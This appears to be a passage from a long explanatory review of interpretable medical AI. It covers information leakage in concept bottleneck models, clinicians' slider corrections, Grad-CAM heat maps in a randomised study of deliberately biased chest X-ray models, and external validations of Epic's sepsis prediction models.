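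*NeRD* (2026), also on skin lesions, reports that accuracy rose from 80.76 to 85.82 per cent after corrections to an average of 2.26 findings per case in 73 cases. The researchers flagged only cases that the model had misdiagnosed, so the corrections could not lower accuracy. The paper presents this as a realistic workflow in which clinicians review flagged cases, but a clinic could not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong.

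Correcting a model's findings can make its prediction worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that judges from successive brain scans whether a tumour is responding to treatment. Its predictions improved a great deal when the researchers corrected the most influential findings first. When they corrected findings in random order, changing more than two made the predictions worse than changing none. Many of the findings depend on one another, so if someone corrects a tumour's size but leaves the old percentage change in place, the model receives contradictory numbers. A busy doctor who corrects whatever she notices may be closer to the random order than to correcting the most influential findings first.

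### When a finding carries more than its name

The main objection to these models is that the findings may not mean what their labels suggest. Most of the models pass on a score for each finding instead of a yes or no. A radiologist would take bone-spur scores of 0.90 and 0.94 to mean the same thing, that there is a spur. But if *g* tends to give slightly higher scores to X-rays from a hospital that treats severe cases, *f* can learn to treat 0.94 as a sign of that hospital. The grade then depends partly on where the patient was X-rayed, while the radiologist sees only the label "bone spur".

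Researchers call this information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that the extra information may concern another finding or the diagnosis itself. Leakage can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever improves the prediction, and the decimal places can hold information beyond the finding.

Leakage can occur even when the findings are useless for the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the scores carried much more information than the findings they were named after, and the leakage grew as the researchers added random findings. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that leakage can also occur with empty findings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models of this design on the same knee X-rays and bird photographs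 as Koh and colleagues. It used heat maps to trace where the findings came from, and its results suggest that graded scores let the second network use information about other findings or the label.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) offers a way to measure the problem:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the uncertainty about the diagnosis *y*. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the yes-or-no findings *c* are known, and the second is what remains when the graded scores *ĉ* are known as well. If the findings leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty and adding the scores reduces it to 0.4, the leakage is 0.2 bits. This definition seems rather broad, because a score of 0.55 may correctly indicate that a spur is doubtful, and that useful information counts as leakage along with the hospital's identity.

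Another measure, in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), compares the model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor given only the true findings. If the model is more accurate, it must be getting information from elsewhere, so high accuracy can be a warning sign. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* describes a model that classifies growths in the colon using 62 named findings. It scored 95.20 per cent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, about the same as an ordinary network. That is encouraging, but the score can't show that the model uses the findings as named. A long list of findings makes leakage easier, according to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), and with enough leakage the findings become much like any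 other hidden layer.

Leakage makes the model's explanation misleading to the doctor, because it names a finding when something else influenced the result. Leakage can also cause her correction to make the prediction worse, even though the finding is now right. When she replaces 0.94 with a plain "yes", she removes whatever else the number carried. Koh and colleagues saw something like this when they set *λ* to only 0.01, which put little weight on the accuracy of the findings during training. Replacing the model's estimates with the true findings slightly increased the error in the grade.

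### What the remedies cost

The simplest fix is to round every score to yes or no before *f* receives it, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding removes the decimal places, but it also removes real uncertainty about the finding, so a spur that is barely more likely than not counts the same as an obvious one.

Another option is to train *f* independently, using only the recorded findings, so that it cannot learn what else the scores might reveal. On knees, this gave an error of 0.435 instead of 0.418, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On birds, the difference was larger, with 24.0 per cent misidentified instead of 19.9. But once all ten knee findings had been corrected, the independent model had the lowest error of the three. It is the better choice only if radiologists correct it a lot, so a hospital would have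 to know how often its radiologists will do so before choosing a model.

Other remedies are less complete. *Promises and Pitfalls* examined three: training *g* before the task is known, adding unnamed dimensions to hold the extra information, and forcing the scores to be uncorrelated. None fully prevented leakage. Developers can also give *f* a direct connection to the image, so that the findings don't have to contain all the information needed for the grade. But then, if a doctor deletes a bone spur from the findings, it may still influence the grade through that connection.

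Some researchers defend leakage, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage* suggests. There is a reasonable case for tolerating it when the list of findings is incomplete. The knee model has no finding for cysts, for example, so if some trace of a cyst reaches *f* through another score, the patient may get a more accurate grade. But accepting leakage for the sake of accuracy would make little sense in a model meant to let doctors check its reasons, though it might suit a model that nobody intends to correct.

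Developers can also train a model to respond safely to corrections, but this has a cost of its own. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied the question with breast ultrasound, using six groups of findings that specialists had labelled and corrections that a program simulated. They separate the effect of corrections into two parts:

error after correction = error before + harm − useful gain

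Harm is the average amount by which corrections worsen predictions, and useful gain is the average amount by which they improve them. A model whose predictions never changed after a correction would have no harm, but also no useful gain. Lai and colleagues compared a method that trains for the worst possible correction with one that trains for the average. In all 21 comparisons, starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case method had less harm, but its useful gain was lower by a larger amount. A hospital that chose the model with less harm would have chosen the one that improved less with its doctors' corrections.

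### Dermatologists at the sliders

Few studies seem to have had clinicians correct the findings themselves. For *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues recruited 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave a second opinion based on 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each finding had a slider, and moving it immediately updated the model's diagnosis. The model was initially right on only seven of the ten photographs.

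Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes in 32 of the 120 cases. Furby and colleagues classed 48 changes as corrections because the participant had moved a slider once, to a point close to one end. They classed the other 45 as adjustments, a category that includes attempts to see how the model would respond. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

The participants' changes generally made the findings more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses, contrary to what the simulations had led people to expect. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model relied on different findings from the ones doctors use. Leakage would produce the same pattern, but they did not test for it. A third possibility is that many of the changes were experiments, which nobody should expect to improve a diagnosis.

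The accuracy of the participants' own diagnoses hardly differed either. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time and those who didn't 78.0 per cent, not a significant difference. The comparison is weak because everyone had sliders and chose whether to use them. With 12 people and ten photographs, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

The study also looked at trust. When participants left the findings alone, they agreed with the model 81.8 per cent of the time, which is more often than the model was right. When they changed a finding, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the sliders made trust more realistic. But people probably used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model, which may explain the difference. Their agreement with the model's final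 diagnosis after the changes was also 65.6 per cent, so on balance the changes didn't bring participants and the model closer together.

The changes applied only to the photograph on the screen, and the researchers describe no retraining. In 2020, Koh and colleagues had asked how a model might learn from corrections to avoid repeating its mistakes. A hospital could save each corrected finding as a new label and periodically retrain *g*, much as the Moorfields team did with its new outlines. However, the Moorfields ophthalmologists were trying to draw accurate outlines, and a senior colleague reviewed them. Nearly half of the dermatologists' slider movements may have been experiments, so a hospital that saved them all as labels could be training its model partly on values the doctors never believed. It would at least need a button for doctors to mark which changes they intended as corrections.

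## Heat maps on chest X-rays: explanations that did not expose biased models

Most neural networks that read medical images have no layer of named findings for a doctor to check or correct. Their predictions usually come with a heat map instead, a coloured overlay like the ones the Covid-19 classifier's developers judged not yet clinically meaningful.

A heat map is meant to at least reveal when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* gives the typical example of a model that calls a tumour high-risk. If the map highlights abnormal tumour cells, a pathologist can judge whether those cells support the prediction. If it highlights a fold in the tissue or a flaw left by the scanner, she has reason to suspect that the model is using a shortcut. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*,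 the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Researchers at the university tested whether clinicians could do this with chest X-rays.

### Computing a heat map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common methods for making these heat maps. It works on an already trained network and needs no extra labels.

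1. The X-ray passes through the network's convolutional layers, which search the image for patterns. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, and each grid has high values where one learned pattern occurs.
2. The user chooses an output to explain, such as the score for pneumonia.
3. The computer calculates a gradient for every cell of every grid. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
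4. It averages the gradients over each grid to get the grid's weight. A positive weight means that the pattern tends to raise the score, and a negative weight means that it tends to lower it.
5. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces any negative total with zero.
6. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and turns the numbers into colours.

In symbols, the heat at cell (*i*, *j*) is

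*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

where *A*ₖ is the *k*th grid and *w*ₖ is the average of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ over its cells, with *y* standing for the chosen score.

Suppose a network has only two grids of four cells each, grid A with a weight of 0.5 and grid B with a weight of −0.4.

| Part of the X-ray | Grid A | Grid B | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
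| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overlay would colour the upper left and leave the rest of the X-ray plain. A real network might have hundreds of grids, each 7 by 7 cells. On a full-size chest film, each cell would cover roughly 5 by 6 centimetres. The smooth edges of the coloured patches therefore come from the stretching in the last step and don't mark the borders of anything the network detected.

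### What the colours leave out

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which pattern the network responded to there or what that pattern contributed to the diagnosis. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) defend explanations in general in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, but concede this point about images. A single pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor who sees the colours over a kidney will recognise the kidney, but she can't tell whether the network responded to it or to something else in the same place.

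Sometimes doctors can't supply what a heat map leaves out either. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* describes networks trained to distinguish two types of heart failure. The heat maps centred on the outline of the heart and the blood vessels of the lungs, where a doctor would expect the evidence to be. But doctors can't reliably tell the two types apart from an X-ray, so they can't check whether the networks interpreted those regions correctly. The paper uses its maps only to illustrate that the networks focused on anatomically plausible regions.

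Grad-CAM also discards evidence against the diagnosis. In the invented example, the upper right of the X-ray lowered the pneumonia score, yet it looks the same on the overlay as the lower right, which had no effect. This can hide bias, as in the University of Michigan team's example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A network trained on it could learn to give women a lower score. Whatever the network used to recognise a woman would then count against heart failure, and step 5 would tend to remove it from the map. A developer could generate a map for the opposite answer, but a clinician reading the standard overlay would see no sign of the problem.

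Software usually rescales the colours so that the strongest region is always bright. A map for a pneumonia probability of 10 per cent can therefore look as vivid as one for 90 per cent.

### 457 clinicians and three biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues ran the randomised study between April 2022 and January 2023 (*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023). The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. An online survey gave them nine vignettes (case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

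For every patient, the clinicians judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct. The first two vignettes included no model estimates and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's estimate for each disease, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

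Three of the six estimates came from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions of the bias:

| Disease | What made the biased model give a high probability |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
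| COPD | Someone had applied a particular filter to the X-ray |

Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the estimates for the other two diseases were sound. The researchers also randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone. Combining the three biases with the two display formats gave six groups.

The results were as follows. The accuracies below the first row are the baseline plus the reported change.

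| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Sound model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Even with heat maps, clinicians lost about twice as much accuracy with the biased model as they gained with the sound one. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. This fits the study's design, since every version of the bias made the model predict a disease too readily.

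With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. The difference is not significant, but the interval is wide. Heat maps might have reduced accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model. The 1.5-point advantage of heat maps with the sound model is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals with and without heat maps overlap a great deal.

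### Why the heat maps did not protect them

For the biased pneumonia model, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. In the University of Michigan's example images, the sound model's heat map highlights part of a lung, while the biased model's highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine, where bone density indicates the patient's age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. The study's first author told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious on purpose and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

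To use such a map, a clinician must understand that the colours mark influence on the prediction, notice that they lie over bone, and infer that the pneumonia estimate is worthless. The map does not help with the last step, because it does not contain the word "age", and many people would not think of age on seeing a coloured spine. She might just as easily assume that the overlay is imprecise, as heat maps often are.

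Many participants also had little reason to suspect a fault. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds didn't know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and fewer than a third had used clinical decision-support tools before. Cinà and colleagues argue for training people who misuse explanations, just as one would teach scientists who misunderstand a statistical test rather than ban the test. They may be right, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test trained users, so their study can't show how much training would help.

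<br>

A clinician who noticed the fault could have ignored the estimate and relied on her own judgement, and her accuracy would then have been about the baseline. Accuracy with the biased model was well below that, which means many participants either missed the fault or saw it and still let the estimate influence them. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which happened. Being influenced by an estimate despite seeing its fault would be automation bias, which a clearer heat map would not correct.

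The COPD bias raises a different problem, because a filter changes the whole X-ray and there may be no particular place for the colours to mark. Heat maps can only highlight regions, so they are poorly suited to revealing this kind of bias, however carefully the clinician looks.

Under the protocol, a clinician who gave up a correct diagnosis for the biased model's answer, and accepted its heat map, would have sent a "revise". The study's performance measure is a better indicator of her understanding than that message, because it compares her diagnoses with the correct ones.

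### Limits of a vignette

Clinicians answering a web survey can't repeat the examination, order another test or see whether a diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid) relieves the patient's breathlessness. Some of the wrong diagnoses in the survey would probably have been corrected quickly on a ward. But a tired doctor on a busy night might look at the map less carefully than a survey volunteer, so it's hard to say whether the study overstates or understates the harm.

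Each participant saw the biased model only three times. A doctor who used it for months might notice, even without a heat map, that it gave nearly every patient over 80 a high probability of pneumonia. But real biases are usually less absolute than the ones in the study, so they would be harder to notice and also less harmful in each case.

The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and the study focused on clinicians who make treatment decisions. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers acknowledged both limitations. Radiologists, who routinely judge which parts of an X-ray matter, might have read the maps better. The study measured only diagnoses, not effects on patients' health, because the participants' answers did not affect treatment.

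### What developers can find with more time

A developer can check a model for shortcuts in ways that a clinician cannot. She can compare thousands of heat maps, use more than one kind of map, run the network again with part of the image covered, or test it on X-rays from another hospital. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* describes a model for detecting a thickened or enlarged left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Its developers worried that the network might rely on pacemakers and other implanted devices, which suggest heart disease without showing the heart's shape. Because of growing concern that ordinary heat maps can give false reassurance about such shortcuts, they used LayerCAM, a newer method, to produce maps from several depths of the network. As another precaution, the heart-failure researchers trained five networks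 from different random starting points and averaged their maps.

Such work can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single case. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* reviews models that detect a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Researchers examining one of these models found that it treated ST elevation, a change in the heart tracing best known as a sign of a heart attack, as evidence against a tear. The review suggests that the model may have learned to recognise patients who don't have a tear rather than those who do. If so, it could perform differently in a hospital with a different mix of patients. A doctor looking at the coloured segments on one patient's tracing would be unlikely to notice this.

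Developers' methods for detecting shortcuts have limits too. *Mask of Truth* notes that they often check for one type of bias and depend on someone already knowing what to look for. An undetected shortcut makes a model appear more accurate than it is, because the test images usually contain the shortcut as well. The model then performs worse on images from elsewhere.

The maps may also be inaccurate. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat-map tools were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of several diseases on chest X-rays. When a map misses a lesion, either the network used another part of the image or the map does not accurately show what the network used. A clinician can't tell which, so even a map that looks wrong doesn't prove that the model is faulty. This ambiguity is a practical problem because some clinical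 practices already use heat maps for quality assurance.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021, *The Lancet Digital Health*) conclude that current explanation methods are not suitable for decisions about individual patients. They instead advocate rigorous internal validation (on patients like those in the training data) and external validation (on patients from elsewhere), and caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* reaches a similar conclusion about regulation. Since many approved devices use models that nobody can interpret, a rule requiring explanations would in practice mean explanations that developers add afterwards, such as heat maps.

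The Michigan study supports this position in one respect. A validation team that reported the model's errors separately for patients over 80 would have quickly found the pneumonia bias with a simple table, whereas the heat maps did not reliably reveal it to clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues recommend carefully validating models for bias before hospitals start using them. The team would still have to think to check age, though, and might never think to check for an image filter.

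Screening for diabetic retinopathy is probably the best example for those who favour validation. ARDA, which Srinivasan and colleagues accept without explanations, performs a narrow task on a standard kind of photograph. If it wrongly flags a healthy eye, a clinician who examines the patient can correct the mistake. If it wrongly clears a diseased eye, there may be no such check, but a heat map would not help much either, because nobody would be looking at it.

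Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals need not choose between validation and explanation. They add that trials are slow and expensive, their patients are often unrepresentative, and their results go out of date. The retinal scan system, though not their example, illustrates the problem. Its error rate was 5.5 per cent, but rose to 46.6 per cent on scans from another manufacturer's machine. A clinic that relied only on the first figure would have been badly misled, even though the system's tissue maps visibly contained layers that did not exist.

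Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison of models with drugs whose mechanism is unknown. They say a model is more like an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because users need to recognise when it is failing. They also say developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures for this claim, but if true, it would be a good reason for developers to keep using explanations even if clinicians never saw them.

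The most important disagreement is about the individual patient. If a trial shows that a tool is right for 95 patients in 100, a clinician knows that about five of the next 100 results will be wrong, but not which five. She needs something that differs between the right and wrong cases, and an explanation might provide it. Cinà and colleagues think this works best with medical records. If the explanation for a prediction is a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician understands those measures and can judge whether they make sense. She can also report a suspicious case, which may lead developers to a fault that affects many patients.

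Validation can't meet the need described in this argument, but it doesn't follow that heat maps can. In the Michigan study, the maps differed between the sound and biased models, but the difference did not significantly improve clinicians' diagnoses. A reliable warning that the model is uncertain about the present case might help more than a heat map. A hospital could find out whether a particular explanation helps by comparing clinicians who receive it with clinicians who don't, including on cases where the model is wrong.

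### What clinicians like and what helps them

Few studies have made that comparison. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases and found 274 papers on healthcare applications. They excluded 84 that had no evaluation with users, and others for reasons such as participants lacking relevant knowledge or a person playing the part of the model, which left 82 studies. They observe that most evaluations measure understanding, trust or performance, and that the value of explanations still has to be proven in practice.

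Those three measures can give very different results. Clinicians can like an explanation because it is clear, because it confirms what they already thought, or because it looks professional, but only clarity is likely to help them catch an error.

A study of psychosis risk shows how strong clinicians' preferences can be. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads transcripts of interviews with people aged 12 to 30 and classifies each person as either healthy or at high risk of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. The software divides each transcript into 15 groups of symptoms, and a language model writes a short summary of each part. A second model classifies each summary, and the system gives the person the majority classification. The system was right for about 91 per cent of the test transcripts. Calling everyone high-risk would have been right for about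 84 per cent, because most of the people interviewed were.

The researchers explained the model's predictions with SHAP, which gives each word a number for its average influence on the prediction. The standard displays are a bar chart of the most influential words and a heat map that colours the words of the transcript. With clinicians' help, they designed alternatives that group the same numbers by symptom or describe them in prose. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants then rated seven formats for interpretability on a five-point scale.

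| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Heat map of words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred the new formats to the old ones, but the top four ratings are too close to rank with only 28 people. The experts also thought the new formats better matched their clinical reasoning and intuition, as the researchers had intended.

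The ten-minute questionnaire measured opinions of the formats but did not test whether any of them helped an expert recognise a wrong classification. There is some reason to doubt that the most popular ones would. The narratives come from another language model, which receives the influential sentence and its neighbours and adds a quotation from the interview. It writes fluently about guilt or rumination even if the classifier responded to an incidental phrase in that sentence. The coloured words are harder to read but closer to what the classifier used. An explanation that sounds like a colleague's reasoning may also be harder to doubt. Fong and colleagues plan to pilot the system at their 24 clinics, where they could include some transcripts that it had misclassified and check whether experts notice the errors.

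Clinicians have sometimes rated heat maps on images much more highly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians from several specialties gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. The review also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map added. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the heat map as well. The prediction accounted for nearly all of the measured improvement, and the further increase with the heat map was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement might have come from seeing the same scans again.

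In other areas of medicine, researchers have barely begun to study how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. The review of aortic models found no study that tested whether explanations changed diagnostic accuracy or clinical decisions. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports a similar gap. Two studies in that review compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explicit explanation method. The studies that did use one generally did not test its effect on clinicians.

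Some studies report more favourable results, but their designs need a close look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, to keep the study short. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have impaired the participants' performance. In that study, an explanation that merely made people more willing to agree would have raised accuracy just as well as one that helped them judge the advice.

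## Sepsis alerts: three hospital systems compared

Sepsis alerts have run on hospital wards for years, so researchers can compare the time of a model's warning with the time a doctor acted. Most studies of heat maps instead showed stored cases to clinicians who had no patient to treat.

Sepsis begins as an infection, often in the lungs or urinary tract. The body's response then gets out of control and damages organs, including ones the infection never reached. Sepsis affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, an article from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, put its share of American hospital deaths at about one in three. Its early signs, such as fever and a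 fast heart rate, also occur in many milder illnesses, and no single test confirms the diagnosis.

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and patients who get them sooner are generally more likely to survive. A patient can deteriorate within hours, and staff spend part of that time noticing the change, finding a doctor and preparing the drug. A correct alert that starts this process half an hour earlier is useful, but a false one may lead to unnecessary antibiotics and leaves staff less time for other patients.

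Sepsis alert software recalculates a patient's risk score from the electronic record every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, it messages a clinician. A lower threshold catches more cases and produces more false alarms. The three systems differ mainly in how they use the score.

| | Epic Sepsis Model | TREWS | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shaped it | A software company, using records from three health organisations | Johns Hopkins researchers, who made changes that clinicians asked for | A team at Duke University, working with the hospital's doctors and nurses |
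| What the doctor received | An alert when the score passed a threshold | An alert with a list of measurements, the most influential ones starred | A phone call from a nurse |
| What happened to the reply | No known effect on the model | The software stored it as a confirmation, a dismissal or a pause | The nurse recorded it |

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside that software, and hundreds of American hospitals switched it on. The model is a logistic regression, the same kind of readable formula that the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s chose over a neural network. But Epic's formula was proprietary, so a doctor who received an alert could not inspect its weights as those researchers had inspected theirs.

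Clinicians at the hospitals that bought the model had little part in making it. A committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose to send an alert at any score of 6 or more out of 100, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Epic defined sepsis by the billing codes in old records, so doctors elsewhere had unknowingly supplied the labels. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called that definition imprecise but said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong.

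*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the developer's figures of 0.77 to 0.83, as given by NHLBI. At the hospital's threshold, it sent alerts in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent).

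NHLBI describes the model as "63% effective", a common misreading of the AUC. The AUC measures how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, not the share of sepsis cases caught, which was only 33 per cent. Of the 6,971 hospital stays with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, or about one in eight.

Even the figure of 843 overstates the benefit, because doctors were already treating most of these patients. Only 183 patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. A doctor would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to reach one such patient.

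The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Those are arguably the hospitals that need a warning most. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites another source's figure that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic alerts in 2023. The intelligibility axioms give no way to interpret an unacknowledged alert.

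### Predictions that echoed doctors' orders

The Michigan group had noticed that scores often crossed the threshold only after a patient had been given antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues therefore asked how well the model did before anyone had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and looked for four kinds of order that suggest a doctor already suspects it:

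- antibiotics
- intravenous fluids
- a blood culture, which tests whether bacteria grow from the patient's blood
- a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen

In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions.

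| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is no better than guessing, so at least at this hospital, the model gave no useful warning of sepsis before doctors had started to respond to it.

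An invented patient shows how a model can look prescient and still be late.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A nurse records a mild fever | 3 |
| 10:20 | A doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture | 3 |
| 10:40 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 11:00 | The software recalculates, with the antibiotics now in the record | 8 (alert) |
| 11:45 | Blood results show organ damage, and the patient meets the definition | 9 |

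The doctor had ordered a culture 40 minutes before the alert, so the alert gave her no new information. A standard evaluation would still credit the model with 45 minutes' warning.

The doctor's order for antibiotics was meant for a nurse and a pharmacist, but it also entered the record, and Epic had included antibiotics among the model's inputs. A doctor's suspicion is a very good predictor of sepsis, since she has seen the patient, so training gave weight to the traces of that suspicion in the record. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage and describe such a model as "looking over the shoulders of clinicians". It made a weak model look strong. Treatment also distorted the pneumonia data, where confounding made a dangerous condition look safe.

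By the performance axiom, the doctor's order was intelligible to the model, because the model's predictions improved when it had the order. The axiom doesn't cover whether the exchange was useful. The doctor's order gave the model information that came back to her as an alert, which helped neither her nor the patient. Such an alert might still be somewhat useful to a colleague who hadn't heard of the doctor's suspicion, but hospitals had bought the model for early warning.

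Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall in performance, because early in a stay the record also contains less of everything else. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so the drop without orders was more than half as large as Epic's. The results for individual orders are consistent with the main result, though. Epic's AUC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a blood culture, which doctors order when they strongly suspect an infection in the blood, and 0.61 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for fluids.

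### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Epic showing that 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

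Their study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. At Michigan, the site of both earlier studies, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The new model doesn't seem to depend much on clinicians' orders, which is an improvement. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

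False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also had to leave out some patients the model can't handle. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases.

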